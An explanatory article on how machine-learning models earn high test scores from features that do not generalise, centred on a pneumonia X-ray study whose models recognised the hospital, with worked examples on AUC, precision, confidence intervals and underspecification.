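# High test accuracy from features that do not generalise, and what it can justify in public decisions

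## What a test score measures and what it assumes

A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives its rule for answering questions from examples. Its developer supplies inputs, such as X-ray images or readings from a water-treatment plant, along with the correct answers, called labels. A training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The developer then tests the model on labelled examples that were not used in training. The share it answers correctly is its test-set accuracy. A score of this kind that a developer or agency cites to propose or defend a model is the model's stated performance.

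A high score on this kind of test is evidence that a model works on data like the test data, but not necessarily on other data. Training and test examples usually come from the same collection, so a misleading pattern in the collection will appear in both. A model that has learned the pattern does well on the test and may do badly elsewhere, as happened with a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

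### Splitting the data

Developers commonly divide their labelled data at random into three parts. They fit the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of it, such as ones that differ in size or training time. They then use the test set, ideally only once, to estimate how well the chosen version does. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

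Models are tested on examples kept out of training because they can memorise the ones they were trained on. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that a modern neural network typically has enough adjustable numbers to fit every training example perfectly. A model with a perfect training score may therefore have just stored the answers, which don't help on new examples. If it scores 100% in training and 70% on the test set, the 30-point difference is the generalisation gap, and a large gap is the usual sign that the model has memorised.

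The validation set and the test set need to be separate, even though the model trains on neither, because choosing a model by its validation score is a weak form of fitting. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a model, all of them truly 90% accurate, and compares them on 1,000 validation examples. Chance alone will typically move each score about one percentage point above or below 90. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the highest score will be around 92%, and the developer will choose that version. Its validation score will then be about two points too high, a bias that scoring it on a fresh test set removes.

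### Accuracy, precision and AUC

Accuracy gives every correct answer equal weight, which causes problems when one answer is much more common than the other. If a town's water is unsafe on 10% of days, a rule that always predicts "safe" is 90% accurate but misses every unsafe day. The 10% is the base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is in the population. Without knowing the base rate, nobody can tell whether 90% accuracy is an achievement.

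Precision is the share of the cases a model flags that are truly positive. A model might catch 80 of every 100 unsafe days and raise a false alarm on 10 of every 100 safe ones. Over 1,000 days in the town, it would flag 80 of the 100 unsafe days and 90 of the 900 safe days. Of those 170 warnings, 80 would be right, so its precision would be 47%. Its accuracy would be 89%, one percentage point lower than that of the rule that never warns anybody, although the model is plainly more useful.

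On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe days, the same model flags 80 unsafe days for every 10 safe ones, so its precision rises to 89%. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a systematic review, warned that researchers build or balance many medical test sets artificially, and that precision measured on such a set, which medicine calls positive predictive value, may not be valid for patients. Very few of the studies in the review gave the counts of true and false positives and negatives, from which a hospital could recalculate precision for its own base rate.

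Many models produce a number for each case, and the user chooses the threshold for acting on it. AUC (the "area under the curve") is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher number than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two unsafe days get the numbers 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe days get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The unsafe day has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs of an unsafe day and a safe one, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does a rule that always says "safe", because it gives every day the same number and every pair is a tie. Since AUC always compares one positive case with one negative, a change in the base rate alone does not affect it. That makes it convenient for comparing models, but one cannot tell from an AUC of 0.83 how many warnings will be false at the threshold a water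 utility uses.

### The margin of error and its conditions

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ examples, the standard 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Course notes from Oberlin College give a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 79% for a model that gets 70 of 100 cases right, which is wide enough to be nearly useless. For a model with 95% accuracy on 10,000 examples, the interval runs from about 94.6% to 95.4%. The "95%" in the interval's name means that if the developer repeated the test with many fresh samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. For planning a test, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that roughly 2,500 examples are enough, in the worst case, to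 bring the standard deviation of the estimate down to one percentage point.

The formula is an approximation that improves as the sample grows. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives a stricter result, which holds at any sample size, from Hoeffding's inequality (a limit on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error is no more than the test error plus $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra term is 1.4 percentage points, so a model with 5% test error has a true error of at most 6.4% by this more cautious bound. Few claims about software come with a guarantee as good as either of these.

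But this guarantee depends on conditions that the word "true" obscures. Each test example must be drawn independently from a single probability distribution, which specifies how likely every possible combination of input and label is to occur. The developer must also settle on the model without using the test examples. If both conditions hold, the guarantee bounds the model's error on that distribution. The bound applies to new cases only if they come from the same distribution.

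Developers can break the condition about not using the test examples by looking at the test set too often. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, if a developer scores many models on the test set and keeps the best, that model's test error will underestimate its true error, "sometimes substantially". According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if $k$ models are scored on $n$ test examples and nobody adapted the models to the test set, the scores can differ from the true values by something on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. A simple strategy that exploits earlier scores can raise this to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 100 models and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the difference rises from about two percentage points to ten. The problem looks smaller in practice, since the same paper cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks still supported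 progress after years of heavy reuse. Its explanation is that the competing models resemble one another, so a hundred of them offer far fewer than a hundred separate chances to score well by luck.

The requirement about new cases is harder to meet. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), new cases come from the same distribution only if identical mechanisms generate and sample the data. For the water model, that would mean the same sources of contamination, sensors, sampling stations and laboratory procedure, with wet and dry days in the same proportions. Random splitting ensures this match between the training and test sets, because chance alone decides which set each example goes into, but it doesn't ensure that next year's water will match the test set. Geirhos and colleagues repeat another writer's description of the same-distribution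 assumption as "the big lie in machine learning" and consider it rarely justified in real-world settings.

A larger test set drawn from the same collection only measures more precisely how well the model does on that collection. Raising the number of examples from 10,000 to 100,000 cuts the margin of error from 0.4 to 0.14 percentage points, but accuracy on an internal test (new examples from the same source as the training data) can still be many points away from the accuracy users will get.

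### Core features, non-generalising features and shortcuts

Whether a model is as accurate in use as it was on the test depends largely on which properties of the input it relies on. A core feature is a property whose relation to the label holds both in the collected data and in use. A non-generalising feature predicts the label in the collected data but predicts it much less well, or not at all, in use. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a non-generalising feature.

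Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with cows. Most photographs of cows show them standing on grass, so a model that sorts photographs into "cow" and "no cow" can do well by detecting grass. The animal's shape is a core feature, and the grass is a non-generalising one. The rule "grass, therefore cow" is a shortcut that fails on a cow at the beach. A model that used shape and a model that used grass could get nearly the same score on a random sample of the original photographs. Researchers call it underspecification when many models score equally on the internal test but behave differently elsewhere.

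Terminology varies widely between papers. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses the common terms "core" (or "invariant") and "spurious" features. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) express this distinction as a formal condition on what the spurious feature adds to the core one. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature: some define it by how a model performs, others by the lack of a causal link to the label, and others by how easily deliberate changes to the input defeat it.

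These definitions can disagree. A barometer reading does not cause storms, but it predicts them about equally well in different towns, so it is suspect by the causal definition and sound by the plain one. The plain definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a model. Under that definition, whether a feature generalises depends on where the model will be used. Grass, for example, is a good cue for a camera that will only ever view one pasture.

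Geirhos and colleagues list "the Clever Hans effect" among the older names for this problem. In Germany in the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and showed in 1907 that Hans was reliably right only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps approached the right number. More sums could not have revealed this as long as a questioner who knew the answer stood in front of him. Pfungst revealed it with a stress test, which is a test on inputs that someone has changed or selected to reveal reliance on a particular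 feature.

### Overfitting, data leakage and distribution shift

Three other problems also make a model perform worse in use than its developer expected, and people often confuse them with shortcuts. The table compares all four for a model that predicts unsafe water.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example | Effect on an internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The model has fitted accidents of particular training examples | It has memorised the dates of past contamination | The score drops, which exposes the problem |
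| Data leakage | Training or testing includes information that nobody will have when using the model | The inputs record whether the town issued a boil-water notice, which happens only after the laboratory result | The score is too high |
| Shortcut | The decision rule rests on a non-generalising feature | The model goes by the station number, because most bad samples came from one station with a broken filter | The score stays high |
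| Distribution shift | The data in use differ from the data the developer built and tested the model on | The utility switches from river water to well water | None, since the test contains no well water |

The categories overlap. The boil-water notice is a case of leakage, and it is also a non-generalising feature because it predicts the label almost perfectly in the records but is missing when someone needs the prediction. A model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Other leakage involves no such feature. If a hospital contributes several X-rays of each patient and the developer splits them image by image, the same patient can appear in both the training set and the test set. A model can then score well by memorising patients, and the test will not reveal the overfitting. For this reason, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging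 (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to state whether they separated the sets by patient or by image.

A shift in the data and a shortcut in the model often occur together, but each can occur without the other. The station-number rule is a shortcut that works harmlessly until the utility repairs the filter. The repair is a shift, and it makes the shortcut harmful. A shift can also hurt a model that has no shortcut. If unsafe days become rarer, precision falls for the arithmetical reason given above, even if the model's features are sound.

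The most important distinction here is between overfitting and shortcut learning. Both involve learning something that was true only of the data at hand. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish them by performance on a held-out test. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails the test, whereas a shortcut passes the test but fails on data that differ systematically from the training and test data. Held-out testing, the standard safeguard in machine learning, was designed to detect overfitting.

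### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, validation is the step in which a developer chooses between versions of a model, whereas in medicine and ordinary speech it means testing the finished product. "Validated on 1,000 patients" may therefore describe either an independent check or a step in building the model. The example of the 50 versions shows why a score from the building step tends to be too high.

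Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, examined how 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images used the word. In 118 papers (58.7%) it meant only choosing or tuning a model, in 74 (36.8%) it meant only testing one, and in 9 (4.5%) it meant both. One paper divided its cases into 400 for training, 45 for "validation" and 95 for an independent test; another chose its best model on a "tuning set" and evaluated it on a "validation set". The methods make the meaning clear in both cases, but a reader who sees only a headline figure cannot tell which sense applies. About a third of the papers (68) had no held-out test data. The sample is weighted heavily towards papers from 2018, so the proportions may have changed since.

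Tejani and colleagues, whose checklist draws on a panel of 72 physicians, scientists, editors and statisticians, discourage the word "validation". They prefer "tuning" for choosing between versions of a model, "internal testing" for a test on a held-out part of the original data, and "external testing" for a test on completely separate data, such as another institution's. An external test generally uses examples from a place, time or process that supplied no training data, but those examples can still be old records. Tejani and colleagues also ask researchers to evaluate models prospectively where they can. A prospective test is more demanding because the developer fixes the model first, and the test then uses cases that arise afterwards in the setting where people mean to use it.

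## A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays at one hospital also detects it at others. As far as they knew, nobody had checked this for any deep-learning model in radiology. They simulated screening by having the models score old X-rays, so no patient's treatment depended on the results.

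### The data and the models

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | Share labelled positive for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

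Zech and colleagues give two reasons why the Mount Sinai figure is roughly 30 times the others. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff take to the bedside of patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also had a broader definition of pneumonia. Software produced them from the radiologists' written reports, marking an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A preprint of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), describes a test of this software on 122 reports that people had labelled by hand. The software identified 34 of the 41 positive reports and correctly marked 74 of the 81 negative ones as negative. So "pneumonia" in this study means that a report described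 findings consistent with pneumonia, which is less than a diagnosis.

The researchers divided the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training (70%), validation (10%) and test (20%) sets, and no patient appeared in more than one set. They kept all the Indiana images for external testing. They then trained a reproduction of CheXNet, a published pneumonia detector, separately on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. The table gives the AUC of each model on each test set.

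| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Combined NIH and Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both (the pooled model) | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model scored 0.931 on its internal test, the combined one, and 0.815 at Indiana, a statistically significant drop (P = 0.001). Each single-hospital model also did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at its own, but neither did significantly worse at Indiana than at its own hospital. The internal score was therefore significantly higher than the external one in three of the five comparisons.

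The pooled model's scores at each hospital are more informative than its drop at Indiana. On Mount Sinai patients it did no better than the model trained at Mount Sinai alone (0.805 against 0.802), and on NIH patients it did slightly worse than the NIH model. Its score rose to 0.931 only when the test mixed patients from the two hospitals, so that figure did not measure how well it worked at any single hospital. Its 0.815 at Indiana was close to its score at Mount Sinai and better than its score at the NIH.

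### Why recognising the hospital raised the score

After outside reviewers had read their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a comparison that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. This rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test.

The counts for the whole collection give roughly the same figure. About 91% of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the negative ones came from the NIH. If one positive and one negative X-ray are drawn at random, about 73% of the time the positive one is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. About 25% of the time both come from the same hospital, which counts as half correct because the rule ties. The rule is wrong in the remaining 2%. Adding 0.73 and half of 0.25 gives about 0.86.

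The same arithmetic explains the pooled model's 0.931. The model scored 0.805 and 0.733 on pairs from the same hospital. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have correctly ranked at least 97% of the pairs that combined a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative. These pairs made up nearly three quarters of the test, and a model can rank them correctly by identifying which hospital each X-ray came from.

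Combining the hospitals' patients in one test also made the model look better as a screening tool. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set, so that the model flagged about 95% of the positive X-rays in each. On the combined test, the pooled model then correctly cleared 71% of the negative ones, but it cleared only 45% when tested on Mount Sinai patients alone and 23% on NIH patients alone. A hospital only screens its own patients, so neither hospital would have seen a rate close to 71%. The 95% figure is also less reassuring on the combined test, because NIH patients supplied under a tenth of the positive X-rays. A model could miss more than half of theirs and still flag 95% overall.

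A model can use the hospital as a shortcut only if the image reveals where it was taken. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model built for Mount Sinai alone could have used a similar shortcut. The researchers discovered why the departments were so easy to tell apart only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

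None of this proves that the pooled model used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that pneumonia was rare at NIH, but it still scored 0.862 on the combined test. By the arithmetic above, it correctly ranked about 90% of the pairs with a Mount Sinai positive and an NIH negative. Mount Sinai's patients were older and many were very ill, so the model may have ranked their X-rays higher because they looked worse, without recognising the hospital. To separate the explanations, the researchers had to change how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia while keeping other things the same.

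### Moving the pneumonia cases between hospitals

They did this by selecting five groups of 20,000 patients from the existing data, with 10,000 from each of the two training hospitals. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The groups differed in how the cases were split between the hospitals. At one extreme, 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, and at the other these rates were reversed. In the balanced group both rates were 5%, so knowing a patient's hospital did not help predict the label.

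The researchers split each group into training, validation and test sets as before and trained a new model for each group. Each internal test therefore had the same imbalance as the training data. They also tested all five models on the Indiana images. In the table, the column for the hospital alone is calculated from the percentages in the first two columns, and the other scores are from Zech and colleagues.

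| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from knowing the hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

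The balanced model scored almost the same on the internal and Indiana tests. Each increase in imbalance, in either direction, raised the internal score and lowered the Indiana score. The five models' ranking at Indiana was the exact reverse of their internal ranking, so a developer who chose the model with the highest internal score would have picked the worst one for Indiana.

The size of the rise also fits the explanation. In the two most extreme groups, about 52% of the positive–negative pairs can be ranked correctly from the hospital alone. If a model ranked all of those correctly and matched the balanced model on pairs from the same hospital, it would score about 0.87. The two models scored 0.899 and 0.849.

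This is the study's best evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut, because the scores changed when the researchers changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. The internal gains were large and clearly not due to chance, and they did not carry over to Indiana. It is less certain that the shortcut made the models worse at Indiana. All four imbalanced models scored below the balanced one there, but the intervals overlap a lot.

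### What the activation maps did and did not show

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. Zech and colleagues published heatmaps for the network that identified the hospital, but not for the one that detected pneumonia. They divided each image into 49 squares. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed especially strongly, and in some images the network had detected the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left or right.

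The maps show that a developer could not solve the problem by covering up the marker, since most of the image revealed which hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues note that Mount Sinai's images are not public, but later researchers found the same thing in other collections. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their best network was 99% accurate even after they cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the top corners. It was also 99% accurate when they removed everything except the lungs, heart and nearby vessels, and 89% accurate when given only thin outlines of the organs.

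The published maps could not show how the pneumonia model reached its answers. Zech addressed this in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, with maps of a network trained on NIH images to detect disease. One patient had suspicious patches in the lower right lung. The network gave this X-ray a 5% chance of pneumonia, a score in the top 3% of the collection, but its map had negative values on two of the most worrying patches and its highest values along the bottom edge of the picture. In another image, the word "PORTABLE" and the side marker counted towards pneumonia, while the finding in the upper right lung counted strongly against it. The network did better with enlarged hearts, where it relied mainly on the heart and adjusted for the type of scanner.

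These pictures are a handful of examples that the author picked. Even a map centred on the lungs and heart would not have shown that the model ignored the hospital, because Dack and Dai's networks could identify the source from that part of the image alone. A much larger test gives further reason for caution. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH collection and examined their heatmaps there and at hospitals in California and Hanoi. They measured how far each map was concentrated on the chest, and tested whether adding this measure to the network's own confidence helped to identify wrong answers. When they calibrated their error detector at the NIH, adding the measure never raised its AUC by more than about 0.01 at any hospital. Recalibrating the detector with a new hospital's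 own labels raised its AUC for missed findings by up to 0.05, but did not make it better at spotting false alarms. For one of the networks, a chest-centred map was associated with slightly more errors at the NIH and with fewer in Hanoi. The evidence that the pneumonia models used the hospital comes from the experiment with the five groups, and the maps only illustrate how they could have done it.

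### The pooled model was still the best one at Indiana

Indiana would still have done best with the pooled model, despite its inflated score. The pooled model scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model and 0.725 for the NIH model. It had more varied training images and more of them, roughly 108,000 compared with about 30,000 for the Mount Sinai model and 78,000 for the NIH model. Apparently it learned more about pneumonia as well as learning to recognise hospitals. In the blog post, Zech makes a similar point about the single-hospital models, which had picked up some features specific to a hospital and others that worked elsewhere.

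So models can rank in the right order on internal tests even when their scores are far too high. All three models ranked the same way on their internal tests as at Indiana. In the five-group experiment the order was reversed, because those models had equal amounts of data and differed only in how useful the shortcut was.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, examined this trade-off with four public collections and nine diagnostic labels. They compared models trained on one hospital with models trained on two, testing both on images from both hospitals. They measured accuracy on the worst of four groups, patients with and without the disease at each hospital, rather than average accuracy. Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 43% of cases (47 of 108), even though half of the test images came from the added hospital. In 37 of those 47 cases,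 accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis would be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell for those whose diagnosis would be guessed wrongly, as one would expect from a shortcut. Pneumonia was among the labels most affected. Compton and colleagues suggest that this may be because pneumonia is hard to see, so a network gains more from recognising the hospital.

They also tried discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals, as the balanced group suggests. This improved 45 of the 47 cases, but the resulting model beat one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of them. The finding does not contradict the result at Indiana. Zech and colleagues measured how well the model ranked patients at a third hospital, and a model can rank patients better on average while making more mistakes about one group.

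The pooled model was the best of the three, but it was still not good enough to use. With a threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, it would also have flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia, or about 2,900 people. Only 1.3% of its warnings would have been right. Even these figures overstate how well it would work in practice, because the researchers chose the threshold using Indiana's own labels, which a hospital would not have for new patients.

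### Thirty-nine cases, and other limits

The Indiana test set had 3,807 X-rays, but only 39 were positive, and the precision of an AUC depends mostly on how many X-rays have the rarer outcome. Each positive X-ray accounts for 1/39 of the AUC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by 0.026. The pooled model's 95% interval at Indiana runs from 0.745 to 0.885. This excludes 0.931 but overlaps with the intervals for both single-hospital models, so the pooled model's lead at Indiana is uncertain.

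The small number also affects the two comparisons in which the researchers found no significant drop. Their abstract describes the performance of the single-hospital models at Indiana as "equivalent", which is too strong. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and its interval at Indiana was 0.674 to 0.838, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of nearly four. The researchers acknowledge that the small Indiana sample may have hidden some real declines.

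The researchers name several other limits. They had no detailed information about the patients, so they could not work out which differences between the hospitals the models had used. The labels add to this uncertainty. Since Mount Sinai's software counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia, a model that recognised Mount Sinai was partly predicting how that hospital's reports had been processed, and not only who was ill. The networks received each X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have removed signs of disease and left them more dependent on other clues. The networks were also not given the patients' symptoms or history, which doctors need to diagnose pneumonia. The researchers also did not fix their plan of analysis in advance.

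An external test would not catch every misleading feature either. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for their sickest patients, so a model that treats a portable image as a sign of pneumonia might score well at many hospitals without detecting anything in the lungs. Zech and colleagues give a similar example from the NIH collection, where many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show the tube used to treat it. A model that relied on the tube could miss emergency patients who have not been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. The researchers therefore wanted prospective tests at a variety of hospitals, including a check on whether the model improves diagnosis.

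## Why a held-out test cannot reveal such features

In the pneumonia study, models scored higher on their internal tests when the hospital better predicted the label. Basic probability shows how any feature that does not generalise can lower a model's error on the test but raise it in use.

### A definition and what follows from it

Tanaka and colleagues divide a model's input into a core feature, $z_{\text{core}}$, and a spurious feature, $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and write $y$ for what the model has to predict. Their definition has two conditions:

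$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in use}$$

The sign $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In the training data, the spurious feature can improve a prediction even for someone who already knows the core feature, but when the model is in use it adds nothing to what the core feature provides. The words "given the core feature" matter because the two features can occur together. Grass may still be more common around cows than around other animals when the model is in use, but it is spurious by this definition if it adds nothing for someone who can already see the animal's shape.

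Let $h(z)$ be the model's prediction, and let $\bar h(z_{\text{core}})$ be the average of its predictions in use over all cases with the same core feature. Tanaka and colleagues show that the model's mean squared error in use is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(z)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h(z_{\text{core}})-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h(z)-\bar h(z_{\text{core}}))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the averaged prediction replaced the model's own. Some of this error is unavoidable because the core feature may not fully determine the label, and the rest comes from using the core feature badly. The last term measures how much the model's predictions vary between cases with the same core feature value. This variation comes from the spurious feature, which adds no information about the label once the model is deployed, so the variation can only increase the error.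 The term is zero if the model ignores the spurious feature.

On an internal test, the spurious feature adds information, so the sum needs a further term, $-2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(h(z), y \mid z_{\text{core}})]$. All the averages are now over the collected data. The covariance is positive if, among cases with the same core feature, higher predictions go with higher labels. Training tends to produce such predictions. When the covariance term outweighs the variation term, relying on the spurious feature lowers the measured error.

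Tanaka and colleagues demonstrated the effect with models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. These algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not the size of the differences between them. The researchers stretched the scale of the test problems unevenly but kept the solutions in the same order. The algorithms performed exactly as before, but 23 of the 59 features describing the problems changed. On the original problems, a model with all 59 features had an R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains) of 0.85, and a model with only the 36 unaffected features had an R² of 0.45. On the stretched problems, the 59-feature model fell to 0.23, while the 36-feature model stayed at 0.45. An internal test would therefore have favoured the model that did worse after the change. The problems came from only 24 mathematical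 functions. Once the researchers allowed for the choice of functions, the smaller model's lead on the stretched problems could have been due to chance, but the larger model's fall could not.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to sort cases into two equally common classes and can use two features. The core feature points to the correct class 80% of the time everywhere. The shortcut feature does so 95% of the time in the collected data but only 50% of the time once the model is in use, which is no better than chance. Within each class, the two features err independently. The table gives the expected counts in 1,000 cases.

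| Core feature | Shortcut feature | Cases in the collected data | Cases in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 760 | 400 |
| Wrong | Right | 190 | 100 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 100 |

In the collected data, the features point to different classes in 230 cases, and the shortcut feature is right in 190 of them. The best rule for those data therefore always follows the shortcut feature. It scores 95% on an internal test, while a rule that uses only the core feature scores 80%. In use, the shortcut rule scores 50% and the core rule still scores 80%. A developer who chose the rule with the higher test score would therefore choose the one that is 30 percentage points less accurate in use.

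The decomposition gives the same figures. If the classes are 0 and 1 and the model answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error equals its error rate. In use, the shortcut rule's average prediction is 0.5 for every case, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Variation around that average adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. On the internal test, these two terms are about 0.16 and 0.18, but the covariance term subtracts 0.29, leaving 0.05.

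More internal test cases would not correct the impression. They would only narrow the 95% interval around the shortcut rule's score, from about 93.6% to 96.4% with 1,000 cases to between 94.96% and 95.04% with a million. A hundred labelled cases from the place of use would be more useful than the million, since they would typically give an interval of about 40% to 60%.

The internal test set does contain evidence against the shortcut rule. The shortcut feature points to the wrong class in 50 of every 1,000 cases. The shortcut rule gets all 50 wrong and the other 950 right, whereas the core rule gets 80% right in both groups. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) splits cases the same way to measure how much a network depends on a shortcut.

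To make that split, someone has to suspect the feature, know its value in each case and compare it with the label. If they grouped the cases only by the shortcut feature's value, the rule would be 95% accurate in both groups and nothing would look wrong. If they examined only the 230 cases where the two features disagree, the shortcut rule would look better than the core rule, because it is right in 83% of them. The test set also has to contain enough exceptions. If the shortcut feature were right in 99.9% of the collected cases, a test set of 1,000 would contain about one exception, which nobody could tell from an ordinary mistake.

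### Equal scores do not identify one model

If a shortcut feature gives the right answer in every collected case, a held-out test drawn from those cases contains no exceptions that could reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues built a small example of this from pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule could sort the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would give the same answers on new pictures of the same kind. The network they trained used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between position and shape. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, although people would expect the network to use shape.

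The pictures are a case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. Many pairs of numbers satisfy $x + y = 10$, and checking the sum of one pair more carefully does not show which pair somebody had in mind. Similarly, a high test score shows that the developer has one of the models that do well on the collected data, but not which one.

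This can happen even when neither feature is perfect. If the core feature in the worked example were also right 95% of the time, the two features would disagree in 95 of 1,000 collected cases, and each would be right in about half of those. A model that followed either feature would score 95% on the internal test. In use, a model that followed the core feature would still score 95%, but one that followed the shortcut would score 50%.

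D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the best rule for the collected data must use the shortcut, as in the original 95/80/50 example. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so a model that ignored the ink could have scored lower on the internal test.

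The difference affects how a developer can fix the model. When the best rule needs the shortcut, models trained in the same way should share the defect, and removing the shortcut lowers the internal score, by 15 points in the example. A developer competing on test scores therefore has a reason to keep it. When the problem is underspecification, models can behave differently in use even if they differ only in the random numbers that started their training, as D'Amour and colleagues found. The developer can then choose a better model without losing internal accuracy, but needs another test to identify it.

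### Why training tends to find shortcuts

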